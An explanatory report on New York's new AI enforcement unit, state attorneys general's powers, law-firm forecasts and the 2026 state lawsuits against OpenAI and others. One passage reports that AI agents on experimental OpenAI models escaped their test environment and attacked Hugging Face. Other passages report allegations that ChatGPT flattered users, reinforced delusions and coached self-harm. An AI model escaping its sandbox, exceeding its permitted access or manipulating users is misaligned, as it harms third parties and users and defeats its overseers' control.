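# New York's ASSET unit and the forecast of more state AI enforcement in 2027

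## What the ASSET unit is and how a state attorney general enforces the law

The AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency Unit, or ASSET unit, is a team in the New York attorney general's office whose main job is to enforce the state's laws on artificial intelligence. Attorney General Letitia James announced it on 17 November 2026, about six weeks before the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, New York's law on the most capable AI models, takes effect. Law-firm commentators soon called the unit the first of its kind and read it as a sign that state attorneys general will open more AI investigations in 2027.

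### The announcement

James placed the unit in her office's Economic Justice Division and chose Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel there, to lead it. The unit will concentrate on consumer privacy, cybersecurity, digital scams and online safety, according to Fox-Sowell's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026). That is a wider field than the unit's name suggests. James's office had already warned the public about AI-generated impersonations of celebrities that promote investment scams, according to *New York creates AI enforcement unit to target scams and privacy threats* (2026), a staff report on the local news site FingerLakes1.com. Such scams can occur without any wrongdoing by the company that built the AI model.

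The unit's staff will bring cases, draft policy proposals, and provide technical expertise to investigations elsewhere in the office. For example, a bureau investigating a lender's automated scoring system could ask them for help without handing over the case.

James already had a team for technology companies, the Bureau of Internet and Technology, in the same division. It enforces New York's data breach notification laws and its privacy, data security and consumer protection laws online. A recruitment notice, the Office of the New York State Attorney General's *Assistant Attorneys General* (2025), mentions the bureau's investigations into harm to young people from social media platforms. The ASSET unit will work closely with the bureau, but news reports of the announcement do not explain how the two will divide cases or give the new unit's staff size or budget. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney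 General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports only that hiring is under way. Without a staff figure, it is harder to forecast enforcement, because the number of investigations the unit can handle could depend heavily on its size.

Under the RAISE Act, an office in New York's Department of Financial Services (the DFS office), separate from the ASSET unit, registers large frontier developers and receives reports of safety incidents, EconoTimes reported. The attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to file a required report.

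The unit enforces some laws that apply to developers, the companies that train AI models, and others that apply to deployers. A deployer uses or offers an AI system in its business, whether or not it built the model, such as a bank that buys a customer service chatbot. The RAISE Act requires frontier developers, which train the most capable models, to disclose their safety practices and report serious incidents. Chatbot operators must disclose that the chatbot is not human and make reasonable efforts to identify and respond to users' suicidal thoughts. A newly signed chatbot law, due to take effect in June 2027, targets features that are unsafe for children. The Synthetic Performer Disclosure Act requires advertisements to disclose when they use AI in place of human performers. Another statute prohibits the harmful distribution of intimate images, including AI-generated ones. The SHIELD Act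 requires companies to take reasonable precautions against data breaches. The unit also enforces New York's general consumer protection law, which does not mention AI.

### The office and its main law

A state attorney general is the state's chief legal officer. *What Attorneys General Do*, from the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG), describes the role as part counsel to state agencies and legislatures and part representative of the public interest. Voters elect the attorney general in most states, according to States United's *State Attorneys General & Your Wallet*. The attorney general's lawyers usually defend state agencies when they are sued. They also bring their own cases against companies, known as affirmative cases, and the ASSET unit's enforcement work is of this kind.

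Such a case usually rests on a state consumer protection law against unfair or deceptive business practices, which lawyers call a UDAP law (for "unfair and deceptive acts and practices"). Every state and the District of Columbia authorises its attorney general to enforce one, according to Open Casebook's online course text *Consumer Protection and State Attorneys General* (2026). These laws are broad enough to cover AI products. In February 2026 William Tong, Connecticut's attorney general, issued a memorandum explaining how the state's existing statutes apply when companies use AI in commercial decisions. The memorandum therefore covers companies that deploy AI as well as those that develop it. The law firm Buchalter draws the same lesson in its commentary *States Do Not Need an AI Law to Enforce AI* (2026).

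New York's version is section 349 of the General Business Law. Until 17 February 2026, it covered only deception. The current text, available in the New York State Senate's *Deceptive acts and practices unlawful* (2025), also prohibits unfair and abusive practices. A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that people cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. It is abusive if it materially interferes with a person's ability to understand a product's terms. It is also abusive if it takes unreasonable advantage of a person's ignorance of the risks, inability to protect their own interests, or reasonable reliance on the company to act for them. A state lawyer might apply that last clause to a chatbot that offers companionship or advice. How courts would respond is unsettled. Gibson Dunn's lawyers write in *New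 York Attorney General Enforcement and Policy Update* (2026) that they expect enforcement and litigation to work out the law's practical limits over the coming years.

The attorney general can use section 349 in ways that an injured customer cannot. A private person may sue over a deceptive practice, but only the attorney general may sue over an unfair or abusive one. The attorney general can also sue a company based outside New York that does business in the state, and need not show that the practice was aimed at consumers. A company has a complete defence if the practice is subject to federal rules or statutes and complies with them.

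### How a case runs

A case may begin with a consumer's complaint about a business. According to NAAG's *Consumer Protection 101*, a member of the attorney general's staff reviews the complaint and decides whether the office should mediate, refer it to another agency, or both. Mediation generally depends on both sides' cooperation, and the attorney general does not act as the consumer's lawyer. But a series of similar complaints can point investigators to a wider problem.

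Customers are less help against an AI developer than employees, who see how the company trains and tests its models. In September 2026 James asked workers with inside knowledge of unsafe or illegal practices at AI companies to report them through her office's whistleblower portal, confidentially and, if they preferred, anonymously, as FingerLakes1.com reported in *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). The appeal cited the RAISE Act, which her office had helped draft and which was not yet in force, along with two laws that were: the SHIELD Act and the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking statute. The appeal is good evidence that her office was looking for AI cases, but only weak evidence that it had one, because James identified no company or investigation.

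The portal dates from October 2019. Maimin and McGee (2019), in *New York Attorney General’s Office Launches First-in-Nation Whistleblower Portal*, described it as the first in the country to take fully electronic and confidential submissions. At its launch, an anonymous informant had to download the Tor browser, which hides where a user is connecting from, and upload the complaint with any supporting files, according to FindKnowDo's *N.Y. AG Launches Online "Whistleblower Portal"*. The informant and the office then used a unique code to stay in touch, so investigators could ask follow-up questions without knowing who the informant was.

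A tip rarely proves anything by itself, so the next step is to get documents. Most attorneys general can issue investigative subpoenas, often called "civil investigative demands", before filing a lawsuit. Many can use them to require documents, written answers and sworn statements, according to NAAG's *State Attorneys General Powers and Responsibilities* (2021). This gives them a large advantage over ordinary plaintiffs, who generally have to sue before they can ask for documents. Attorneys general may also write to a company to make sure it keeps the evidence. After a security incident at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, a coalition of attorneys general demanded that the company preserve all potentially relevant documents, data and communications, and asked it to protect employees from retaliation, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding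 Transparency From OpenAI*.

New York's attorney general can issue subpoenas under section 349 and under section 63(12) of the Executive Law, which is reproduced in Justia's *General Duties* (2025). Section 63(12) covers repeated or persistent fraud or illegality in business. "Repeated" includes conduct that affects more than one person, so the threshold is lower than it sounds. The section also doesn't specify which laws the conduct has to break, which probably explains how James could tell AI workers that her office's civil authority extends to violations of a federal anti-hacking law.

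The lawyer who issues the subpoena may stay with the case to the end. The Office of the New York State Attorney General's *Assistant Attorney General* (2026), a recruitment notice for the office's Nassau branch, lists the job's duties as planning strategy, issuing subpoenas, conducting depositions (questioning witnesses under oath), drafting the papers that start a lawsuit, negotiating settlements and conducting trials.

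Before suing under section 349, the office must notify the company by certified mail and give it five business days to argue in writing against the suit. The office can skip this step when it seeks a temporary court order and the attorney general finds that advance notice would be against the public interest.

The attorney general can resolve many matters without going to court. Under section 63(15) of the Executive Law, the attorney general may accept an "assurance of discontinuance" instead of suing. The company agrees to stop the practice and may also agree to pay towards the cost of the investigation. If it breaks the agreement, evidence of the breach is prima facie proof in any later suit that it violated the underlying law, and the company then has to rebut that proof. Because these assurances take the place of lawsuits, a count of lawsuits misses some enforcement. The two sides can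 also settle after a suit has begun, through a consent judgment.

If there is no settlement, the office can ask a court to order the company to stop and to return money it took unlawfully. It can also seek civil penalties, as well as damages under Section 63(12). Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 350-D* lists a maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation, and Gibson Dunn puts the maximum at $10,000 when the consumer is a senior citizen. A single penalty is trivial for a large technology company, but if a court treated each of 10,000 affected users as a separate violation, the maximum at the lower rate would be $50 million.

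The office's record in 2025, before the ASSET unit existed, suggests the range of possible results. Gibson Dunn's review includes a judgment of more than $1 billion in the office's actions against high-cost lenders, a $16.75 million settlement with a food-delivery platform over its tipping practices, and cease-and-desist letters that effectively shut down 26 online "sweepstakes casinos" in New York. The firm's lawyers noticed that the office increasingly combined payments with compliance monitors, industry bans, changes to how a company operates and other such terms. For an AI company, these terms could matter more than the money. The office also lost in a court of appeals, which rejected its antitrust case against a national pharmacy chain.

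### Cases that several states bring together

When a company's conduct affects people in many states, several attorneys general may investigate it together or coordinate their lawsuits, which is called a multistate action. NAAG's *Multistate Consumer Protection Actions* traces the modern practice to a settlement with General Motors in the late 1970s. The litigation against the tobacco industry was by far the largest such action. It ended in 1998 in an agreement with 46 states and has led to payments of more than $200 billion.

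The Equifax case is probably a closer model for AI. In 2017 the credit-reporting company announced a data breach affecting nearly 150 million people. A coalition of attorneys general investigated its security and found that Equifax had known of a critical flaw in its software and failed to fix it. Equifax settled with fifty attorneys general, agreeing to a $425 million fund for consumers and $175 million for the states. It also had to reorganise its data security team and monitor its systems regularly. The terms applied to its operations nationwide.

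When NAAG published that account in December 2021, states were concluding about 25 to 35 multistate settlements a year, and some attorneys general had set up specialist units for subjects such as data privacy. New York often joins these multistate coalitions. A unit with technical staff could have more influence in them than its size suggests, because a state with no AI specialists can join an investigation led by a better-equipped office.

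## The law firms' case that the unit signals more investigations in 2027

On 25 November 2026, eight days after James announced the ASSET unit, the law firm Crowell & Moring published a short client alert, *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit*. Similar commentary appeared that month on Legal500, a law firm directory that also publishes material written by the firms. Crowell's lawyers claimed that the unit is the first of its kind and that state attorneys general will open more AI investigations in 2027. The reasoning below that connects these claims comes from Crowell's other alerts and from competing firms, not from the 25 November alert.

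On 5 November, two days after the state elections and before James announced the unit, Crowell & Moring published *2026 State Attorney General Elections: What Businesses Should Expect*. The firm took the results as a sign that enforcement would rise in 2027, with AI among the likely areas alongside data centres, health care, antitrust and consumer protection. It told businesses to prepare for more investigations under existing laws. Because this forecast did not depend on the unit, James's announcement is at most additional evidence for it.

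### What a new unit adds

Lawyers whose job is to enforce AI laws will look for companies that break them. In a general technology bureau, a possible case against a chatbot company competes for staff with cases about data breaches and social media. A specialist unit has fewer competing demands on its time, and its staff should need less preparation to question an AI company well. Because the unit has a public name, informants and other agencies also know where to send information. This argument is an inference from how offices usually work, and it would be much stronger with figures showing that earlier specialist units increased their offices' caseloads.

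In February 2026, the law firm Hollingsworth described how other attorneys general organise their offices around priorities. New York and California have units for consumer protection, public integrity and financial crimes, and New Jersey, Illinois and Washington have units or initiatives aimed at particular activities. On this view, a new unit is decent evidence of what an attorney general cares about, however many cases it brings. But there was already evidence that James cared about AI, because her office had helped draft the RAISE Act and she had asked AI workers for tips two months earlier.

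The unit may also take over many cases that the office's Bureau of Internet and Technology would have brought anyway. If James staffs the unit by moving lawyers out of the bureau, the number of AI cases may rise while the total number of technology cases stays the same. New hires would add capacity, so the firms' evidence about money and staff matters more than the unit's existence.

Gibson Dunn's *The Rise of the State Attorneys General* (July 2026) reported that many attorneys general have bigger enforcement budgets and more staff. It cited a New York Times report that thousands of lawyers had left federal agencies since January 2025, many of them for Democratic attorneys general's offices and advocacy groups. A state office that hires a former federal investigator gets someone who already knows how to run a large case. In May, Cleary Gottlieb's *State Attorneys General Increase Investigations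 in Response to Perceived Federal Gaps* singled out California and New York as states with increased funding.

Not all of this capacity will go to AI. Gibson Dunn's lawyers also described Democratic attorneys general going to court to check federal policy, and those lawsuits leave staff less time for AI investigations. Cleary's lawyers found that much of the increased attention went to practices that allegedly harmed ordinary consumers, especially in health care and financial markets. Some cases in those fields could involve AI, for example if an insurer used a model to deny claims, but most do not.

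The new laws are a more direct reason to expect cases. The RAISE Act's duties begin in January, and no one can investigate a breach of them before then. The attorney general can sue over false statements as well as missing reports, and Orrick's *State Attorney General Update* (2026) put the penalties at $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The act allows new kinds of cases, but perhaps not many, because few companies train the most capable models. The consumer protection laws that already apply to every deployer probably matter more for a national count of investigations.

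### The attorneys general who take office in January

The elections of 3 November 2026 give the forecast its broadest support, because they affect many offices at once. Democrats began the year with 24 of the 51 attorney general's offices, counting the District of Columbia's, and Republicans with 27, according to Crowell & Moring's *Key Takeaways to the State Attorneys General* (2025). Democrats then kept all their seats and flipped five, according to the unofficial results in Law360's *State AG Race Wins Set To Give Dems Control Of Most Offices*. WilmerHale's *2026 State Attorney General Elections* (2026) lists the five as Georgia, Iowa, Ohio, Texas and, if the expected result holds, Kansas. These results would leave 29 Democrats and 22 Republicans. Eleven new attorneys general take office in January, so about half of them will replace someone from their own party.

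Holding a majority of the offices has no legal effect, because attorneys general do not vote as a body and each can investigate under state law without the others' consent. The election results matter because they will give individual offices new priorities and coalitions new potential members. WilmerHale's lawyers expect the balance among multistate coalitions to shift, so that a company could face a Democratic-led investigation in a state that recently supported Republican-led efforts.

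WilmerHale also wrote that many of the incoming attorneys general have signalled some scepticism about AI, but that virtually all had focused on affordability, consumer protection, competition and corporate accountability. Its profiles of individual winners also emphasise these broader interests. Tanya Miller, who won in Georgia by roughly 11 points, has concentrated on grocery prices, utilities and antitrust, and WilmerHale expects her to pursue scams, robocalls and predatory lending too. Nate Willems, who beat Iowa's Republican incumbent by 51 to 49, campaigned on issues including workers' rights and affordability, and promised a unit to recover stolen wages. Either could end up with AI cases, since a robocall can use a cloned voice, but these agendas are better evidence for more enforcement in general than for more AI enforcement.

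In Texas, a change of party could leave the amount of AI enforcement unchanged, because the attorney general-elect, Democrat Nathan Johnson, may pursue different companies but not more of them. *New wave of Democratic attorneys general may reshape the justice system* (Brown, 2026) discusses how the Democratic victories could affect which lawsuits states file. The current Republican attorney general, Ken Paxton, is already active. In September 2024 he settled with a healthcare AI company over allegedly misleading claims about its product's accuracy (Crowell & Moring, *States are Taking Action on Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). He later sued television manufacturers in five separate cases, alleging that they unlawfully watched their customers (DLA Piper, *The State AG Dispatch*, 2026).

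Paxton's record weakens the argument based on the elections, but not necessarily the forecast. If Republicans and Democrats both bring these cases, enforcement could rise whoever wins. WilmerHale's *State AG Enforcement Action* (January 2026) reported that attorneys general of both parties were increasingly working together on investigations and litigation. It linked the states' prominence to slower federal enforcement in some areas. Cleary's lawyers quoted California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, making the same point: "if they're not going to do it, we'll do it."

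Democrats also won control of Congress on the same day (O'Brien, 2026, *Democrats swipe 5 attorney general posts*). WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), published on 17 November, the day James announced the unit, discusses what this means for AI companies. Candidates from both parties had campaigned on job losses, on electricity bills that people associate with data centres, and on children's use of chatbots. The firm's lawyers expect the new majorities to use hearings, document requests and subpoenas, and to ask how companies test their models before release and monitor them afterwards.

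WilmerHale's lawyers told companies to check that any voluntary commitments match what they are telling Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. The advice suggests how congressional oversight could lead to state cases. If a company tells a committee that it shortened its safety tests but tells customers that it tested thoroughly, a state attorney general could use the first statement as evidence that the second was deceptive. Still, this argument is less direct than the one from the attorney general elections. The alert's leading prediction is about Congress. On the states, the firm expects far more legislation and advises companies to assess their exposure wherever a new attorney general is arriving. Swain Wood and Paul Connell helped write both this alert and the firm's election alert, so the two are best counted as one opinion.

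Timing also makes 2027 hard to forecast. Crowell's lawyers conceded in their alert of 5 November that campaign commitments indicate priorities but that their timing and implementation remain uncertain. An attorney general who takes office in January has to appoint deputies and decide what to do with open cases. An investigation that begins in the autumn might not become public until 2028, if at all.

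### Whether the unit is the first of its kind

Attorneys general had set up other bodies to deal with AI before November 2026, so whether New York's unit is the first depends on how similar those bodies are to it. The best known is the AI task force that Jeff Jackson of North Carolina, a Democrat, and Derek Brown of Utah, a Republican, announced on 13 November 2025. They created it with the Attorney General Alliance, a bipartisan nonprofit where attorneys general discuss policy and enforcement, and with AI developers including OpenAI and Microsoft. The task force is meant to identify and develop safeguards for consumers, with a focus on child safety, according to Regulatory Oversight's *North Carolina and Utah AGs Launch AI Task Force* (2025). The organisers also planned a "standing forum" to follow developments in AI.

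The firms disagreed about how close the task force came to enforcement. Kelley Drye's *State Attorneys General Announce AI Task Force* (2025) described it as a way to coordinate investigations and enforcement as well as regulatory strategy. Crowell & Moring's *Bipartisan State Attorneys General and Industry Leaders Launch National Task Force* (2025) emphasised the partnership with industry, but also said that companies might face more coordinated enforcement as a result. Crowell's description fits the membership better, since attorneys general are unlikely to plan an investigation of OpenAI in a meeting that OpenAI attends. They could get to know one another there and plan a multistate action elsewhere, which may be what Kelley Drye's lawyers had in mind. The task force is a forum, and each attorney general keeps the power to issue subpoenas.

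New Jersey came closer in January 2025, when its attorney general at the time, Matthew Platkin, and the state's Division on Civil Rights launched a Civil Rights and Technology Initiative to address discrimination by AI and other new technologies. It began with guidance on how the state's anti-discrimination law applies to AI and the announcement of a Civil Rights Innovation Lab that would use technology to prevent and remedy discrimination. The initiative was a programme inside an attorney general's office almost two years before the ASSET unit, but it dealt with a single field of law. By January 2025, the attorneys general of Massachusetts and Oregon had also issued guidance on AI, without setting up a team to go with it.

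The ASSET unit differs from these because James gave a named group of lawyers the job of bringing AI cases under many different laws. Neither the task force nor New Jersey's programme therefore contradicts the claim that the unit is a first. California is harder to compare because its attorney general has more money than before and a range of specialist units, and could have assigned lawyers to AI full-time without announcing it. If Bonta had already done this, New York would be first only in giving the team a name. The ASSET unit also works on data security and online scams, so it is not purely an AI team.

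The forecast depends more on whether other states copy New York than on whether New York was first. One unit in one office cannot do much to raise a national total unless it leads multistate actions or other attorneys general set up their own units. They might, since ideas for specialist units seem to spread. WilmerHale's lawyers noted that a number of Democratic attorneys general had made promises like Willems's pledge of a wage theft unit. But the same example suggests that a new attorney general with money for one specialist team may spend it on something other than AI.

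In November 2025, Crowell's lawyers had also written that the task force signalled "a meaningful shift" in state regulation of AI, and had told companies to prepare for potentially greater regulatory attention. A year later they drew much the same conclusion from an enforcement unit. The unit is much better evidence, because James created it to bring cases. But if a firm would read an industry forum, a set of guidance and a team of litigators all as signs of more enforcement, clients learn less than it seems from its reading of any one of them.

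### How earlier forecasts turned out

Crowell's lawyers have expected state action on AI since at least August 2023, when they attended a regional meeting of attorneys general and described the discussion in Crowell & Moring's *Attorneys General Are Watching the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). They expected the offices to monitor whether generative AI led to unfair or deceptive practices, and thought some might use existing consumer protection laws against companies. Paxton did so in his settlement with the healthcare company, thirteen months after the meeting. In January 2025 the lawyers said the trend of state action on AI was likely to continue. They listed privacy, intellectual property and cybersecurity as the first areas of concern and added that these would not be the last, which makes the forecast very broad.

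A larger test of the 2026 forecasts came on October 14, when eight attorneys general filed separate but coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI under their states' consumer protection laws, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026). Several firms had described something similar in advance. In June, Benesch's *Where AI Regulation Stands Today Part 2* (2026) warned of coordinated action by several attorneys general using existing laws, and listed consumer-facing AI tools among the high-risk areas. Over the summer, Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) told companies that attorneys general were not waiting for AI-specific legislation. Both firms were describing what was already happening as much as predicting what would come next, but they correctly identified the legal route the eight states took.

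In *AI Trends For 2026*, published on JD Supra, the law firm Morrison Foerster told companies to expect attorneys general to be among the country's most active AI regulators that year. The October lawsuits fit that prediction too. The firm also thought state legislators would concentrate on child safety, where federal preemption seemed less of a threat. New York's newly signed chatbot law is one example.

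Cleary's alert is harder to score. Its lawyers expected a greater risk that state and federal enforcement would diverge, and the October lawsuits are consistent with that, but AI was not among the sectors they emphasised. Orrick's update mostly reported news, covering the RAISE Act and a letter in which 24 attorneys general opposed a federal inquiry that they feared could threaten state AI laws. The Act's duties do not begin until January 2027, so events in 2026 could not show how often New York will use the powers Orrick described.

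The firms anticipated the elections less well. Troutman's lawyers named Michigan, Arizona, Kansas and Wisconsin as races to watch, and only Kansas appears to have changed party. The other four flips came in Georgia, Iowa, Ohio and Texas. This suggests that even firms that follow these offices closely had a limited view of who would run them in 2027, though naming a race to watch is not a prediction of its winner.

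A year earlier, Griswold, Ridgway and Hutchins of Skadden had also argued from election results, writing in *Corporate Compliance Remains Critical as State Enforcement Initiatives Gain Momentum* that the governors' and attorney general races of November 2025 had added momentum to state enforcement. Only Virginia's attorney general's office changed party then, although New Jersey was also due to get a new attorney general. Firms drew almost the same conclusion in 2026 from five flips, a much bigger change. As with the task force, the wording of the alerts is a poor guide to how much has changed.

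So the firms have mostly been right about the direction, which gives their forecast some support, but less than a run of correct predictions usually would. Forecasts of "more" and "among the most active" are hard to get wrong when companies are putting AI into more products every year. AI would have come up in more investigations even if attorneys general had not changed their priorities. Many investigations also stay confidential, so few people have the figures to contradict a firm that predicts more of them.

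### What the firms have to sell

These firms earn money when companies worry about attorneys general. Crowell & Moring's practice page, *State Attorneys General*, advertises defense in investigations, regulatory "check-ups" and day-to-day advice. The firm's alert on the AI task force ended with an offer to review contracts with AI suppliers and update companies' AI policies. In March, Arnold & Porter (2026) announced its own task force to defend clients against attorneys general. The press release, which appeared on Legal500, opened by warning that clients face increasing scrutiny. DLA Piper's newsletter mentioned Paxton's lawsuits against television makers partly to report that the firm had won dismissal of the case against its client.

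This interest probably affects which forecasts get published more than whether they are true. A firm has little reason to send an alert saying that enforcement will stay about the same, so readers mostly see predictions that it will rise. Agreement among the firms is also much weaker evidence than agreement among independent forecasters would be, because the firms watch the same elections and announcements, write for the same clients, and all benefit if those clients decide to prepare.

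On the other hand, these lawyers can know things that outsiders do not. A firm that represents a company under investigation sees the subpoena long before the public does, if the public ever does. Crowell's team includes former senior officials from the attorney general's offices in New Jersey and the District of Columbia, and the firm says it has close relationships with most attorneys general and their senior staff. In July 2025 it co-hosted a discussion of privacy and cybersecurity enforcement with the Democratic Attorneys General Association. Crowell & Moring's *Crowell And DAGA Co-Host Fireside Chat On Emerging Compliance And Enforcement Priorities* (2025) lists New York's chief deputy attorney general, Chris D'Angelo, among the speakers. That access could make Crowell's view of James's intentions better than a guess, though the firm also advertises it to attract clients.

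The firms also have some reason to be careful, because a general counsel who spends heavily on preparing for an investigation that never comes may not trust the next alert. Remarks that don't help sell the firms' work, such as Crowell's admission that the timing of the new attorneys general's plans is uncertain, deserve the most weight.

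## The view that state enforcement against AI companies had already begun

States filed at least twelve lawsuits against AI companies in 2026 before James announced the ASSET unit, the last of them a day earlier. New York filed none of them. Most of the lawsuits rely on consumer protection laws that long predate chatbots. These cases suggest that the unit follows an already strong trend, so its creation is weak evidence that a new one is starting.

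The main published versions of this argument predate the unit, so they are not replies to the law firms. Zweifel-Keegan, Washington managing director of the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, wrote on 23 October that attorneys general were using the same methods against AI developers that they had used against social media companies. The article describes a "new willingness to act quickly" and treats the change as having already happened.

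Buchalter's lawyers had made the legal part of the argument in March. State law prohibits certain conduct, whatever technology a company uses for it. If screening software rejects job applicants because of their race, the state can sue for discrimination without mentioning AI. A company that exaggerates its chatbot's accuracy has deceived its customers, and competitors that use an algorithm to coordinate prices have restrained trade. Once a lawyer describes the facts in these terms, AI becomes "legally unremarkable". The firm's example was Paxton's 2024 settlement with the healthcare AI company under the Texas Deceptive Trade Practices Act.

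Attorneys general had been preparing to use existing law for some time. *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*, by The Innovation Attorney, reports that their national association published an analysis in February 2025 of how existing state laws apply to AI products. The analysis identified consumer protection, children's privacy and data protection statutes as the main tools.

The best evidence for this view is the subpoena that James served on OpenAI on 12 June 2026 on behalf of a coalition of 42 states, reported in Harvey's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (2026). She requested records on advertising, how the company keeps users engaged, how it handles consumer and health data, its treatment of minors and older people, and sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. OpenAI confirmed that a group of attorneys general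 was investigating it and said it was cooperating, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026). When James appealed to AI workers for tips in September without naming a company, her office had already been investigating OpenAI for three months.

The forecast of more investigations in 2027 is consistent with this view. A trend that began before the unit is a better reason to expect them than the unit itself. But the trend also makes the forecast harder to meet, because states were already suing often in the year that 2027 will be compared with.

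### The eight lawsuits of 14 October

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. Arizona's Kris Mayes is the only Democrat among them.

*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight suits share counsel and contain long identical passages. Because the offices are separate, they probably hired that counsel from outside. If so, an attorney general with no AI specialists can still bring a large AI case, which weakens the argument that a state needs a unit like New York's. Zweifel-Keegan thinks the attorneys general filed separately, instead of pursuing a joint settlement, because they want local juries to hear the cases. That explanation fits Arkansas, Nebraska and West Virginia, which all filed outside the county that contains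 the state capital.

The states mainly allege that OpenAI told the public ChatGPT was safe when it knew otherwise. They say the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice, reinforced delusions, and coached some users to harm themselves or other people. They say OpenAI designed it to be agreeable and to imitate compassion so that people would trust it and keep using it. They also accuse the company of releasing one model after another with too little safety testing, despite warnings from insiders.

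Arizona's complaint is a good guide to how these facts become legal claims, because it relies entirely on consumer protection law. Mayes alleges that OpenAI made false statements about safety, suitability for teenagers, human oversight and its app store age ratings, and that it hid design features that make users dependent on the product. She also accuses the company of two unfair practices, selling an addictive product without adequate testing or age checks and providing "unlicensed, unverified, and often inaccurate" medical, legal and accounting advice.

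Her remaining claim concerns AI agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer without step-by-step instructions. In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI software. Mayes alleges that OpenAI failed to secure its tests and hid the resulting hacking incidents from consumers. Iowa's complaint has a separate count on the testing of autonomous agents. This is an unusual use of consumer protection law, since people harmed by an agent that escapes may never have bought anything from OpenAI. The states address this partly by arguing that customers relied on false assurances. *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they also allege a public nuisance, claiming that the company endangered residents' health.

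Some states added privacy claims. Arkansas sued under its Children and Teens' Online Privacy Protection Act and its Deceptive Trade Practices Act, alleging that OpenAI collected children's data without proper age checks and kept it too long. It also alleged negligence and defective design, combining more legal theories than the other states. Montana alleges that the company took minors' data and precise location without consent. Montana's privacy law also restricts design features that prolong a minor's use of a service, unless the minor or a parent has agreed to them.

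The remedies Arkansas seeks would change OpenAI's research as well as its product. The state wants $10,000 for each violation and another $10,000 for each one that hurt an older or disabled person, plus damages and refunds for users, according to *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety* (Stan, 2026). It has also asked the court to stop OpenAI testing its most advanced models until outside monitors confirm that the safeguards work. It wants models that can improve themselves prohibited until the company shows that they will act in line with human values. A judge would find it much harder to decide when a developer had met that condition than to calculate a fine.

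OpenAI answered that ChatGPT has age-specific protections that many other AI products lack, and that "no system can be perfect". An Associated Press report carried by Fortune, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), noted that all the incidents in the complaints may predate the version for teenagers that OpenAI introduced in August. The states replied that it is far from clear that the current product is any less dangerous. Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, had found the week before that some of the new protections did not work as intended. Even if they all worked, the states could still seek penalties for what OpenAI said earlier, although a judge might see less need to order changes.

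In late October the suits were still at their first stage. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), an article from the technology newsletter Platformer, OpenAI is likely to argue that the First Amendment protects ChatGPT's output as speech, and that the people harmed were in crisis before they opened the app. Iowa's case will pass in January to Nate Willems, who could continue it, settle it or drop it.

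### The method from the social media cases

In 2023, 42 attorneys general sued Meta, alleging that it designed its products to be addictive to children. In August 2026, Meta settled with nearly every state for up to $18 billion and agreed to stronger child-safety measures on Facebook and Instagram. Two months later the eight states made similar claims against OpenAI.

Platformer's article calls New Mexico's separate case against Meta the template for the OpenAI suits. A jury there imposed $375 million in civil penalties under the state's Unfair Practices Act because Meta had told the public its platforms were safe for children. The state argued that Meta knew they were not. In August a judge ordered a further $567 million in relief, bringing the total to $942 million.

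An attorney general who sues for deception can concentrate on what the company told the public and what its staff knew at the time. Internal warnings and safety tests then become the main evidence, and whistleblowers become valuable. In an ordinary injury claim, by contrast, a family has to show that the product caused a particular harm, which is hard when the victim was already unwell. The states also argued against Meta that social media features which keep people engaged are a form of manipulation, and they now make the same argument against OpenAI about flattery and simulated emotion.

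Bernard and Hendrix suggest that the Meta settlement may have made the states more eager to bring cases against large technology companies. That is plausible, because a lawyer who has spent three years on such a case has arguments, experts and drafts ready for the next one. It also means that the states did much of their preparation for AI cases while working on social media cases, so a count of AI investigations would have missed it.

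The Meta litigation was also slow. The settlement came almost three years after the 2023 lawsuits, and a similar timetable would take the OpenAI suits into 2029. The cases filed in 2026 will probably occupy state lawyers throughout 2027, which could leave fewer people free to start new ones.

### Other cases in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 attorneys general mostly sent warnings. In August, 44 of them wrote to AI companies about child safety without making specific demands, and a second broad warning followed in December, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*. A few offices went further. In July, Massachusetts announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender, over its automated underwriting. In August, Paxton announced that he had sent civil investigative demands to Meta and Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters that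 users can befriend. The Massachusetts case is the kind Buchalter's lawyers had in mind, since it involved a deployer and long-established lending rules.

In January 2026 Kentucky sued Character.AI's developer. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* recommended the complaint as a template for other states to adapt under their own consumer protection and privacy laws, and under rules for online services that children use. The eight OpenAI suits have much in common with Kentucky's complaint, though commentators on those suits cite Meta as the model.

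California opened an investigation on 14 January into sexually explicit images that people had made without consent using Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Nine days later, 35 attorneys general wrote to xAI to demand stronger action.

Pennsylvania used licensing law against Character.AI. Lawyers at Troutman Pepper Locke called the action a landmark example of a wider priority, according to PYMNTS's *State AGs Expand AI Enforcement Using Traditional Consumer Protection Laws* (2026). Regulators generally accept that a doctor may use AI as an aid, but they object when a company markets a product as a replacement for one. Licensing law is useful to a state here because a company may violate it merely by offering the service, even if the advice is good.

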